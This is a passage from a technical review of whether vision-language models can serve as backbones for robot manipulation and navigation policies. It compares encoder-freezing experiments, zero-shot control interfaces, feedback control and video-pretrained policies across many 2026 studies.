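Other comparisons are mixed. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also tested nine backbones and found only a weak relation between general ability and control under ordinary robot training. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports that larger backbones were not uniformly better on real robots, and that only PaliGemma 2 had any success at folding shirts. But in *VLANeXt Family* (2026), more capable VLMs generally made stronger policies. General scores are therefore unreliable for choosing a backbone,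 though they probably help somewhat.

### Freezing the vision encoder

To find out which parts of a VLM have to change, Zhang and colleagues froze one part at a time, keeping its weights fixed while robot training adjusted the rest. They also trained some models from random weights, with no pretraining at all. Each cell gives the Calvin score and the SimplerEnv success rate:

| VLM | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen | Random starting weights |
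|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 / 48.0% | 2.86 / 24.0% | 3.85 / 46.9% | 1.38 / 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 / 46.8% | 2.82 / 25.5% | 3.87 / 49.0% | 1.77 / 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 / 55.3% | 0.50 / 13.3% | 3.49 / 52.3% | 1.13 / 14.5% |

Freezing the encoder hurt every model badly. The number of trainable parameters can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a frozen encoder still has 7.6 billion, twice as many as the whole 3B model, and does much worse. Image resolution doesn't explain it either, because raising it from 224 to 768 pixels slightly widened the performance gap between frozen and trainable encoders. PaliGemma with a frozen pretrained encoder even did a little worse than PaliGemma trained from random weights.

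Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the visual part of the VLM, not the language part. Their evidence about the language part is weak. Word embeddings only give each token its starting vector, and the language network that processes those vectors, which holds most of the parameters, was free to change in all of these runs.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) attached a larger action-generating network to Qwen3-VL-2B and tested it on LIBERO. The policy succeeded 79.5% of the time with the whole VLM frozen, 89.2% with the encoder trainable but the language network frozen, and 90.8% with everything trainable. Adapting the encoder alone was nearly as good as adapting the entire model, but they didn't test adapting only the language network.

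Changing the language network may also improve robot control. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its vision encoder frozen, then froze the whole VLM and trained an action head on it. Fine-tuning on recorded actions raised the policy's success rate on LIBERO from 73.9% to 81.5%, and fine-tuning on questions and answers raised it to 79.6%. Because the encoder was frozen, both gains must have come from changes to the language network. On Calvin, however, fine-tuning on actions reduced the average number of completed tasks from 2.16 to 1.26.

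### Is the problem only that simulators look unreal?

A VLM's encoder has learned mostly from photographs, so it may need retraining simply because simulated scenes look strange to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-VL-4B some preparation before policy training. They took the real recordings in BridgeData V2 and converted the arm movements into tokens with FAST, a method that compresses a run of movements into a short list of symbols. The VLM then learned to answer with those tokens when it received an image and an instruction. In one version the encoder could change during this preparation, and in another it could not. The table gives success rates on SimplerEnv after policy training:

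| Parts changed in preparation | Encoder frozen in policy training | Encoder trainable in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language network only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language network and encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

The left column matters most. Preparation raised success by 18 points when the encoder could change, but by almost nothing when it was frozen. Both the preparation and the policy training used only real images, so the encoder can't have improved by getting used to the simulator's look. Zhang and colleagues infer that features useful for answering questions about images are poorly suited to fine control, whether the images are real or simulated.

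This rules out one explanation, but the encoder may have needed training on robot camera images in general, not on actions specifically, because those images differ from most web photographs. The researchers could have tested this by training the encoder on captions for the same BridgeData images and then freezing it, but they did not.

The preparation also used the same recordings as the policy training, so in effect the encoder learned part of the task in advance. It closed 63% of the gap between a frozen encoder and a trainable one. When the encoder could change during policy training, preparation added only 3.1 points, or three more successes in 96 attempts, which could easily be chance.

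How much a VLM gains from such preparation may also depend on the form of the actions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) pretrained Qwen3-VL-4B with different action heads and then replaced them. Training with OFT, a continuous head, helped a lot if the policy kept that head, but the same backbone did poorly with two other heads. Training with FAST tokens helped a policy with a different head, but only slightly.

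### What the pretraining contributes

The runs from random weights are the best evidence in favour of VLM pretraining. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed an average of 1.77 tasks on Calvin instead of 4.06, and the other two models' scores dropped by an even larger proportion. Training on robot demonstrations alone fell far short of replacing what the models had learned in pretraining.

It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from images. Starting from random weights erases both the language network's training on text and everything the model learned from image-text pairs, so the comparison shows only the value of pretraining as a whole. A policy with a pretrained language network and an untrained encoder would show how much each kind of training contributes.

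Zhang and colleagues describe VLM training and robot training as two paths that run together at first and then diverge. On this view, a VLM gets most of the way to a representation useful for robot control, then specialises in something else. This account fits their results, but they didn't measure where the paths diverge.

### Does it help to ask a VLM about robots?

If VLMs lack experience with robots, one possible remedy is to train them to answer questions about robot scenes, such as which object is closer to the gripper, where to place a cup, or whether a grasp succeeded. This is called embodied question answering. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training, mostly of this type, on Qwen2.5-VL before turning it into a policy.

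None of the extra training improved control on Calvin. After training on Robo2VLM, a set of 667,000 questions drawn from real robot recordings, the 3B model's score on that dataset's own test rose by 60%, but the policy's Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. Training on pointing and on spatial questions also left the 3B model slightly below its starting score. Losses under 0.1 are within the error expected from 1,000 attempts, but the two largest, 0.17 and 0.18, probably aren't. Those came from RoboBrain 2.0, a version of the 7B model specialised for robots, and from training on image generation, which included drawing depth maps. Kim and colleagues also found that RoboBrain 2.0 produced the worst policy of the VLMs they compared, although it had the best reasoning scores.

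*Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) seems to conflict with this. It introduced ERIQ, a test with 6,052 questions based on real robot trials, covering spatial perception, planning, recognising and correcting mistakes, and what a person nearby wants. The researchers report a strong positive correlation between ERIQ scores and success at manipulation.

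Their most informative experiment compares ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B before it learns a picking task from 1,200 robot episodes. It measures two things separately: whether the robot approaches the object that the instruction names, and whether it completes the task. These are averages over three kinds of instruction:

| Pretraining | ERIQ score | Approached the right object | Completed the task |
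|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original VLM | 58.6 | 15% | 4% |
| Questions only | 82.7 | 23% | 2% |
| Actions only | 0.0 | 51% | 13% |
| Questions and actions | 80.4 | 73% | 12% |
| Questions and actions, with questions also in the final stage | 80.4 | 75% | 27% |

Only the second row resembles Zhang and colleagues' design, and its result agrees with theirs. Training on questions alone raised the ERIQ score by 24 points without raising task completion. It did make the robot somewhat more likely to approach the right object, but Calvin's score doesn't measure this because it counts only completed tasks.

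Question-answering data helped much more when combined with action data. Adding it to action pretraining raised the rate of correct approaches from 51% to 73%, and keeping it in the final stage doubled task completion. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this combination, so the two studies mostly test different things. Liu and colleagues' model also outputs actions as tokens, just as it does words, so both kinds of data share one format.

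The claim of a strong correlation is harder to accept, because the correlation between ERIQ score and task completion is close to zero across these five versions. This is mainly because the version trained only on actions scored zero on ERIQ yet controlled the robot better than the version trained only on questions. That zero probably means the model could no longer produce valid answers. Fan and colleagues' model also stopped writing valid text after training on actions alone. It completed 10.7% of tasks in randomised scenes, compared with 69.4% for a version that had kept training on general questions about images.

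Text seems to help control most directly when it is close to being an action itself. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write a short text before each action. On one benchmark, the policy succeeded 19.0% of the time without this text. Stating the goal lowered success by 1.2 percentage points, and stating a plan lowered it by 0.8. Describing the next movement, such as "move left 4 cm", raised it by 4.1 points, and listing the gripper's upcoming positions in the image raised it by 4.8.

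### Earlier comparisons with CLIP

Roboticists were comparing pretrained encoders for control before VLAs existed. In *Simple but Effective: CLIP Embeddings for Embodied AI* (2022), Khandelwal and colleagues built EmbCLIP, a set of simple agents that used a frozen CLIP encoder to process images. One agent led a public leaderboard by 20 percentage points on a task that required finding objects in simulated rooms. Image-text features evidently suited that task, which depends heavily on recognising objects.

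The results were different for manipulation. Nair and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder called R3M on first-person video. It learned partly by judging which frames were close together in time and partly by matching clips to descriptions. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, policies using R3M had success rates more than 10 percentage points higher than policies using CLIP. R3M and CLIP differed in both training data and objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from motion.

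Pictures of hands at work, taken from the right viewpoint, may be useful for robot control even without any motion. VC-1, a visual encoder that Majumdar and colleagues released in 2023, had the highest average score of the encoders they compared on 17 tasks, though none was best at everything. Its training data came largely from first-person video, but it learned by filling in hidden patches of single frames, so it never had to relate one moment to the next.

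### Control features and knowledge of dynamics

A policy that imitates demonstrations needs features it can use to work out the right movement, such as the position of a drawer's handle relative to the gripper. These control features describe the present state, whereas knowledge of dynamics is about how an action changes that state. A model can have either without the other. For example, it could predict that a spoon will jam the drawer and still miss the handle by three centimetres.

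The experiments in *VLM4VLA* examine features used for control. A vision encoder receives an image but no action, so it can only represent the state for the rest of the model, not compute what a particular action would do. The preparation on BridgeData V2 used only the demonstrator's movement as a target, not its outcome, so the 18-point gain came without direct training in forward prediction. The model could still have learned something about effects indirectly, because demonstrators choose their movements for what they will achieve.

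A model can therefore be poorly suited to control without being ignorant of dynamics, but the two problems can have a common cause. An encoder that discards details captions leave out, such as the height of the spoon's handle, would hamper both a policy that has to steer around the spoon and a model that has to predict what happens to the jam.

Image-text pretraining can produce good features for control. Fan and colleagues built a VLM with no separate vision encoder, so a single network processes image patches and words together from the first layer. They pretrained it on captions, conversations and similar image-text data. With this network frozen, the policy succeeded on 90.9% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 79.5% with a frozen Qwen3-VL-2B. The models' pretraining data and capacity also differ, so the design may not account for the whole gap.

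Within their network, the early layers were the most useful for control. A policy that used only the first 28 of 40 layers had a 94.9% success rate, compared with 86.7% for one that used only the last 28. This would make sense if fine spatial detail is easiest to read in early layers and fades as later layers process what the words require. But access to early features is not enough by itself. When the researchers let a policy read intermediate features from Qwen3-VL's frozen encoder, its success rate fell from 79.5% to 64.9%.

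Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji (2026) make the most direct comparison of outcome prediction with other training in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* They gave Qwen3-VL-4B different kinds of extra training, then trained the same policy design on each version. One of their two tests, LIBERO-Plus, repeats LIBERO's tasks with changes such as new camera angles and lighting.

| Extra training | LIBERO-Plus | Calvin |
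|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 4.36 |
| Embodied questions (Robo2VLM) | 86.4% | 4.38 |
| Embodied questions (VQASynth) | 87.3% | 4.34 |
| Producing successful grasps | 85.9% | 4.32 |
| Predicting whether a grasp collides and whether it holds | 87.5% | 4.42 |
| Grading grasps by closeness to a successful one | 88.1% | 4.45 |
| Grading, then learning to rank similar grasps | 88.8% | 4.54 |

Predicting collisions and stability, which is forward prediction in words, improved both scores slightly in all three training runs. Grading the same grasps helped more, even though the grades came from geometry alone and no simulator had tried the grasps. This suggests that adding fine spatial discrimination is more useful than adding knowledge of outcomes.

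The margin is small, though, and the two kinds of training also differ in how much information each answer gives. A grade distinguishes a grasp that misses by a few millimetres from one that misses the object entirely, whereas a yes-or-no outcome records both as failures. The grades also match outcomes fairly well, since in pairs of one successful and one failed grasp in simulation, the successful grasp had the higher grade 89% of the time. Thiagarajan and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen during this extra training, so these gains, unlike those in *VLM4VLA*, came from changes to the language network.

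Training a VLM-based policy to predict the future scene can also improve its performance. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), adding this task raised the success rate of a policy built on Qwen3.5-2B from 77.0% to 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, with the same architecture and training settings. The policy may have learned something about dynamics, or the extra task may have forced it to keep spatial details it would otherwise have discarded. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

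## How can general vision-language models control robots without robot training?

In the second half of 2026, several research groups used VLMs to control robots on a range of simple tasks without training them on robot data. They left the models' weights unchanged and redesigned the commands a model can give and the feedback it gets. Their success suggests that VLMs already know something about the effects of actions. Some of the resulting agents matched policies that had learned from dozens of demonstrations per task, although VLMs had often failed at zero-shot tests such as sitting a simulated body on a sofa.

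### One control step

*VLMs are Native Action Models*, from October 2026, uses explicit action-space grounding. The VLM writes each movement of a robot arm as a line of numbers, and the prompt shows what those numbers mean in the current camera image.

At each step, the model gets two copies of the picture from a camera on the arm's wrist. One is plain, and the other has three coloured arrows that start between the gripper's fingers. The red arrow runs across the gap between the fingers, the blue arrow points forward along them, and the green arrow is perpendicular to both. A second camera gives an overview of the table. The prompt also contains the instruction, an explanation of the arrows, how far open the gripper is, and the distance to the nearest surface along the blue arrow. The model reasons about all this and then writes one line in four parts, separated by vertical bars. The example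 line in the prompt breaks down like this:

| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `0` | The task is not finished |
| `+0.40,-0.10,+0.91,+6.00` | Move 6 cm in the direction of the first three numbers: about 2.4 cm along red, 0.6 cm against green and 5.5 cm along blue |
| `+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,-45.00` | Turn by 45° about the blue arrow, in the negative direction |
| `+1.00` | Open the gripper fully |

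Ordinary geometry software converts the line into joint angles. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model writes the next line.

With this interface, Qwen-3.8-27B succeeded in 79.4% of trials on a real arm, over six tasks with 30 trials each. It closed a laptop every time and pushed a drawer shut in 93.3% of trials, but put a banana on a plate in only 66.7% and folded a towel in 33.3%. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations of the same tasks with the same arm. The middle columns give success rates by the number of demonstrations per task. The last column gives the rates with unseen objects in new positions, using 50 demonstrations for the VLAs:

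| Policy | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Unseen objects, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.9% | 76.1% | 90.6% | 96.7% | 40.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 38.9% | 67.8% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 37.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 66.1% | 82.8% | 88.9% | 28.1% |
| π0-FAST | 30.6% | 56.7% | 77.8% | 85.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, no demonstrations | 79.4% | | | | 77.3% |

The researchers conclude that about 30 demonstrations per task are enough to match the VLM without robot training. That is roughly right for π0.5, but the other three models needed 40 or 50.

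The last column shows each policy's performance when objects moved, but the objects themselves had also changed. The demonstrations already varied the positions, so unfamiliar objects may account for much of the VLAs' decline. Image-text pretraining should be good for recognising unfamiliar objects.

The VLM generally failed at a second set of tasks, such as opening a laptop, hanging a cup on a peg and folding a T-shirt. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of each task, it averaged 67.2%, close to π0-FAST's 70.0%.

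### Choosing from named moves

*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has Gemini 3.1 Pro choose from a short list of moves in named directions, turns and gripper commands instead of producing numbers. Each move covers 2 cm if the wrist camera can see the target and 4 cm if it can't. The surrounding software gives the model text about the gripper's height and contact, has it split the task into steps, and makes it retry when the gripper closes on nothing.

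In the ten main tasks, a real robot had to put one of five objects on a plate or in a bowl, with 10 trials per task. Gemini succeeded in 89 of the 100 trials. π0.5, fine-tuned on 164 demonstrations, succeeded in 39. Those demonstrations included a block, a banana and a tennis ball but no teddy bear or chess piece. In the 40 trials with the teddy bear or chess piece, Gemini succeeded in 38 and π0.5 in 10.

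In Li, Song and colleagues' *MotorMind* (2026), the model also chooses the distance, as in "move forward by 12.20mm". The same VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, makes the plan, proposes the moves, watches them happen and judges whether each step is complete. Li and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which repeats LIBERO's tasks with changes. They ran 240 episodes with changes and apparently 60 without:

| Change to the task | MotorMind, no robot training | π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO |
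|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 98.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 58.3% | 98.3% |
| Objects altered | 46.7% | 95.0% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 51.7% | 36.7% |
| Different target or goal | 58.3% | 23.3% |

The trained policy is far better until the objects move or the goal changes, which would be expected if it relies on the scene or on remembered places. On a real robot arm, MotorMind succeeded in 95% of 120 attempts to put an object in a bowl or box. In half of the attempts, a person moved or replaced an object partway through.

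Li and colleagues trace most of the failures in simulation to three sources. The most common was poor visual grounding, where the model went for the wrong object or place. In many other cases, it declared the task complete too early. It also sometimes repeated a motion that had no useful effect in that situation. Only the last looks much like a failure to predict what an action will do.

Switching to a stronger VLM, GPT-6 Sol, with no other change to the system, raised success from 66.7% to 83.3% in a comparison that seems to cover 30 episodes per model. Allowing more time did not help. Success was 66.7% with a five-minute limit and 60.0% with a one-hour limit, so more attempts would not fix the remaining errors.

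### Finding the way with four commands

Navigation needs even less setup. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 general models one forward-facing camera view and four basic commands: forward, left, right and stop. Some tasks add commands to tilt the camera. The model decides when to look and gets no map, position or collision signal.

Zhou and colleagues tested each model on 100 episodes from each of six benchmarks set in simulated buildings. Two benchmarks involve following a written route, three involve finding a named kind of object, and one involves answering questions about a building. On R2R-CE, a route-following benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the goal 83.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 46.0%, averaged over three runs. A human tester using the same interface reached it 94% of the time. The best published policy trained for navigation had scored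 77.4%, but on a full R2R-CE validation set, so the comparison isn't exact. On the other route benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 89% and the tester 83%. Zhou and colleagues can't rule out that developers trained the models on these benchmarks.

A review of 18 routes that Claude Opus 5.5 failed found that in 11 of them, the model committed to a wrong turn or landmark and never undid the choice. In 10 of the 18, the robot was also blocked at some point without any warning, because the interface reports a requested move as carried out even when a wall prevents it. In one case, the robot pushed against a doorway for more than 100 commands while the camera view stayed the same.

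### How looking again replaces prediction

All these systems take a small action, look at the result, and act again. Engineers call this feedback control, and it can work with a very poor model of what actions do.

Suppose a gripper has to move 20 cm to the right to be above a lemon, but the arm covers only 60% of any distance the VLM commands. With only one move, the gripper would miss by 8 cm. If the VLM looks again after each move and commands the remaining distance, the error shrinks to 3.2 cm after the second move, 1.3 cm after the third and 0.5 cm after the fourth, even though the VLM never learned that the arm falls short.

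In general, let $e_t$ be the remaining distance and $g$ the fraction of each commanded move that the arm carries out. Then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - g\,e_t = (1-g)\,e_t,$$

and the error shrinks as long as $g$ is between 0 and 2. An arm that overshoots by half would swing past the lemon and back, but would still settle on it. The method fails if the arm moves the wrong way or more than twice as far as it should.

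Show-Harness moves the gripper in fixed steps, so the model doesn't have to choose a distance. If it can identify which command moves the gripper right, it can repeat that command until the gripper is within about half a step of the lemon. Precision then depends on step size. When Chen and colleagues shortened the step from 2 cm to 1 cm, success at stacking blocks and inserting pegs rose from 60% to 82%, with no change to the model.

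Their other experiments also show how much the system depends on visual feedback. On the five tasks with a plate, Gemini succeeded 96% of the time when it chose one move at a time and 74% when it always had to commit to several moves before seeing the result. The lower score is still fair, so Gemini could evidently work out the combined effect of a few short moves through empty space. In MotorMind, removing the model's ability to revise its plan when something goes wrong cut success from 66.7% to 36.7%.

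Feedback corrects errors about how far a command moves the arm, but not errors in the model's perception. If the model estimates the lemon's position 3 cm too far to the left, the gripper will settle 3 cm to the left of the lemon, however many new images the model receives. A system like this should therefore fail mostly through wrong targets and wrong judgements about when to stop, which are the two main failures in MotorMind.

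This may also explain an odd result in *VLMs are Native Action Models*. Removing the distance figure from the prompt cut success from 79.4% to zero on every task. If feedback only had to correct the size of each move, this should have slowed the robot down, not made it fail. But the wrist camera looks roughly along the fingers, so the model may have been unable to estimate the remaining distance and correct its moves.

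### Where looking again is not enough

Some actions can't be corrected afterwards. A robot that nudges a full glass off a table can't undo the spill, even if its camera captures it clearly.

Some events are over too quickly for a VLM to respond. The VLM that MotorMind usually uses took an average of 0.28 seconds to answer a short test question, and a dropped cup falls about 37 cm in that time. GPT-6 Astra answered more accurately but took 8.7 seconds. Li and colleagues report that MotorMind picked up and placed objects from a moving conveyor in 80% of five tasks, but the belt moved at only 1.5 mm per second.

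Contact causes a different problem, because a camera doesn't measure force. A peg that has started to enter its hole can look just like one that is pressing on the rim. In *TacZero*, Tanaka (2026) tries to supply the missing information for peg insertion by giving a general VLM readings from touch sensors, as numbers or as arrows drawn on the camera image, with no extra training. Tanaka presents the system as a starting point for further work on tasks that involve contact.

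The relevant part of the scene may also be out of view. Zhou and colleagues put a navigation agent on a real four-legged robot whose front camera cleared a doorway before its body did. The agent could turn too early and wedge the robot's rear in the door frame. To avoid that, it would have had to predict where the robot's body would go.

The jammed kitchen drawer shows the limit most clearly. The model can choose the right direction from the general rule that pushing closes drawers. But once the spoon's handle hits the counter, the next picture still shows a half-open drawer, so following the same rule means pushing again. MotorMind's repeated, ineffective motions may come from loops like this. To escape, the model has to predict that laying the spoon flat would let the next push succeed, even though doing so doesn't itself close the drawer. Feedback can show that pushing has failed, but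 choosing to move the spoon requires some knowledge of dynamics.

### Learning the rules by acting

A model that doesn't know what an action does might still be able to find out. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to learn the rules by acting. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game at the benchmark's release in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1%.

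By November, the best models were scoring above 70%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard test setup. He reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference between Astra's scores is another sign of how much the software around a model affects its results.

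This is remarkable progress, but a grid game is limited evidence of how well a model predicts physical dynamics. Its cells have no weight, stiffness or friction, and the model doesn't have to estimate forces or distances from a camera image. Nothing in the game changes while the model chooses its next move. A good score shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules through trials, but not that it can predict what will happen to a physical object, such as a spoon, before acting on it.

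Chen and colleagues ran a small test of the same ability on a real arm. They replaced the names of the six directional moves with arbitrary symbols and didn't explain them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to try each symbol, compare the pictures from before and after, and write down what the symbol did. It identified 23.3% of the effects correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing, and completed the task in 1 of 20 episodes. When the prompt explained the symbols, the model did nearly as well as with ordinary names.

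Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out a month later, no leading model could learn the rules of its games. Repeating the test with a model from November would help show whether the new ability to learn such rules extends from grid games to robots with cameras and arms.

### Did the interface reveal knowledge or make it unnecessary?

These results may mean that VLMs already knew enough to control robots and that earlier interfaces kept them from showing it, as the explicit action-space grounding paper argues. The paper's best evidence is that the same model's success rate rose from 0% to 79.4% when it was given drawn arrows and the distance. With both still provided, turning off the model's reasoning cut success to 11.7%, so the prompt alone didn't account for the gain. Navigation results also support this reading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.3% on R2R-CE when it ran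 its own search, but only 65% and 69% inside two older systems that fixed the order in which it looked, planned and moved.

However, the interface seems to have revealed mostly spatial knowledge. The arrows show the model what its commands mean, and the distance indicates where things are. Neither shows what happens to an object when the gripper touches it.

There is also a good deal of evidence for the other reading, that these interfaces removed most of the need to predict. In MotorMind, the VLM draws a box around the target in each camera view, and software calculates the target's position from the boxes. The software then reports the remaining distance in the same direction words the model uses for its moves, so choosing the next move can be little more than copying. In Show-Harness, the prompt explains the effect of every move, and the model did very poorly when it had to discover those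 effects itself.

A test of single decisions also suggests that MotorMind's usual VLM doesn't have a rich understanding of actions. It chose the right next action in 36% of 80 questions. Li and colleagues call this the weakest of the three skills they tested, but with 14 possible answers, 36% is well above chance. The VLM was arguably worse at judging whether a movement had brought the robot closer to its goal, scoring 55% when guessing would get 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% and 76% on the same two skills.

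Interfaces also matter less as models improve, because stronger models need less help with movement. Zhou and colleagues replaced the basic movement commands with a choice among nearby points picked by a trained program. This raised the small Qwen3.5-4B from 5% to 43% on R2R-CE, but Claude Opus 5.5 only from 82.3% to 83.7%. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of interfaces, starting from direct motor commands, and Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's performance depends heavily on how abstract its commands are.

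The second reading explains more of the robot-arm results. Most of the successful tasks involve moving a gripper through empty space, closing it on an object and letting go. A model that sees well and knows its directions can do this with very little forward prediction. The results are therefore consistent with the low scores on prediction tests, where the model can't see the outcome as it could through a robot's camera. But they refute the stronger claim that a VLM needs robot data before it can control a robot at all.

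MotorMind could provide a more direct test. With each move it proposes, its VLM writes down the outcome it expects, and the system records what the robot actually did. Comparing the two would measure forward prediction in the same episodes in which the model controls the arm. If the expectations were poor even in successful episodes, success must have depended mostly on feedback.

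## Does training on video or on actions supply what image-text pairs lack?

If image-text pairs fail to teach what actions do, training on transitions should improve robot control more than training on an equal amount of captioned material. An ideal test would train one copy of a model to caption a set of clips and another to predict how the clips continue, then train both on the same robot demonstrations. Roboticists have mostly run less controlled comparisons, in which the model trained on transitions also had more parameters, more data or more robot footage. Some of their smaller experiments come closer to the ideal, and these give more mixed results than the main ones.

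### Decoding movements from an unfinished video

The policy in *mimic-video* is built on Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with 2 billion parameters. Generators of this kind learn by repairing noisy clips. Training takes the encoding of some real future frames, $z^0$, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z^\tau = (1-\tau)\,z^0 + \tau\,\varepsilon$$

The network receives this mixture along with the last few real frames and an instruction, and learns to predict $\varepsilon - z^0$, the direction from the clip to the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until $\tau = 0$.

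Generating a finished video before each movement would take too long, so the policy stops denoising early. It passes the unfinished clip through the first few layers of the generator and gives the resulting internal vectors to an action decoder. This smaller network also receives the robot's joint positions and generates a short sequence of movements. In the fastest setting, the policy stops at $\tau = 1$, before removing any noise. The vectors are still informative because the generator receives the real frames and the instruction and has to start predicting the future from them.

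That setting also gave the best average results in a simulator. The developers suggest that finished videos contain errors absent from the real footage used to train the decoder. When they instead supplied the true future from an expert's recording, success was nearly perfect, even with a generator that had not been adapted to robots. This indicates that inferring actions from a correct future is easier than predicting that future.

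To compare video with image-text pretraining, the developers attached the same kind of decoder to the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma and used the same robot data. They call the result a π0.5-style policy, although it lacks π0.5's extensive robot pretraining. The video-based policy succeeded 46.9% of the time on SimplerEnv, compared with 35.4% for the PaliGemma-based one. On three of LIBERO's suites, the video-based policy scored 93.9% and the PaliGemma-based one scored 85.9%.

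The SimplerEnv result is the weaker of the two. If each of its four tasks had the usual 24 attempts, the gap is 11 successes out of 96, and eight of those 11 come from one task, which involves an eggplant. The VLM-based policy was better at stacking blocks. Choosing the best stopping point separately for each task raised the video-based policy's success rate to 56.3%, but the developers chose those points using the test tasks themselves.

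The difference in data was more striking. On LIBERO, the video-based policy matched its rival's best score with a tenth of the decoder training data. With one demonstration per task, or 2% of the data, it still succeeded 77% of the time. However, these fractions cover only recordings with actions, and the developers had already fine-tuned the generator on robot video. In their real-robot experiments, they used 200 hours of footage for the generator and about two hours for each decoder. A lab with plenty of video and few recorded actions would benefit, but the total amount of robot footage did not fall tenfold.

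This is a fairly good comparison. The decoder and the robot data were the same, and the VLM was the larger backbone, so size can't explain the result. But the pretraining data differed in amount and content as well as in motion. Lin and colleagues list robot manipulation among the scenes in the training data of Cosmos-Predict, so its advantage may come partly from having seen robots at work. The developers also adapted the two backbones differently, by predicting video in one case and action tokens in the other. (Their real-robot tests can't help here, because the rival policy was a small network with no VLM in it.)

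It is also not obvious that such a generator has learned environment dynamics. It receives an instruction but no action, so it learns

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell) \quad\text{rather than}\quad p(s' \mid s, a).$$

When a video generator receives an image of the half-open kitchen drawer and the instruction "close the drawer", the most typical continuation shows the drawer closing. The generator could produce that clip, including the spoon, without representing what a push of a given force would do.

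### Is it the backbone or the prediction task?

*VLANeXt Family* reports what happened when its researchers kept their training recipe and replaced the VLM with Wan2.2, a video generator. They trained one version of the new policy only to output actions and two versions to predict the future video as well. All the policies learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations:

| Backbone | Trained to predict | LIBERO average |
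|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Actions | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Actions | 98.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | Actions | 95.6% |
| Wan2.2-5B | Actions and video, kept apart | 98.2% |
| Wan2.2-5B | Actions and video, with access to each other | 97.6% |

With video pretraining alone, the policy did slightly worse than the VLM-based one, despite its larger backbone. Keeping the video task during robot training added 2.6 points with the same backbone and demonstrations. In the better of the two versions, the part that generates actions can't read the predicted frames, so the benefit must come from how the extra task changes what the network learns.

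This does not contradict the results of *mimic-video*, where the generator kept predicting video while it adapted to robot footage, then stayed frozen while the decoder learned to produce actions. Both results fit the idea that video pretraining helps only if robot training preserves what the model learned from it. But the 4-billion-parameter VLM matched the best video-based policy without predicting any video. All these scores are also close to the maximum on a benchmark that rewards repeating demonstrations.

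The same researchers also trained the VLM-based policy to predict an encoded image of the scene eight steps ahead. This raised success on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus from 87.7% to 90.3%, but nearly tripled the resources needed for training. An alternative that needed almost no extra resources raised success to 93.1%. It splits each run of movements into slow and fast components and penalises errors in the slow ones more heavily. Because that penalty doesn't involve predicting how scenes change, an improvement of two or three points is not good evidence that a policy has learned dynamics.

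What the policy predicts also matters. On ordinary LIBERO, predicting the encoded image lowered the average from 97.4% to 96.4%. Predicting features from DINOv3, an image encoder that captures content more than appearance, raised it to 97.7%. Predicting the last frame of the episode instead of the next few steps lowered it again, to 96.6%.

At an early stage of the design, success on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus fell from 56.2% to 50.2% when the VLM also received several earlier frames, even though that VLM, Qwen3-VL, had learned from video. This agrees with the earlier finding that models trained on clips and captions still relied on objects.

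### Lending a forecast to a VLA

World Pilot keeps the VLM and adds a video model beside it. At each decision, Lin and colleagues run a frozen WAM called Cosmos Policy, which produces an encoding of the coming scene and a rough plan of movement. The VLA takes in both. First, the internal vectors of the VLM, $H$, draw on the encoded future, $D$, through attention:

$$\bar{H} = H + \text{CrossAttn}(H, D)$$

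Each vector can draw on the parts of the predicted scene relevant to it while keeping its original content. Second, the system compresses the planned movement into a single token and adds it to the start of the action generator's input. The VLA can follow this hint or depart from it. Giving the generator every step of the plan worked less well, apparently because this also passed on the plan's errors.

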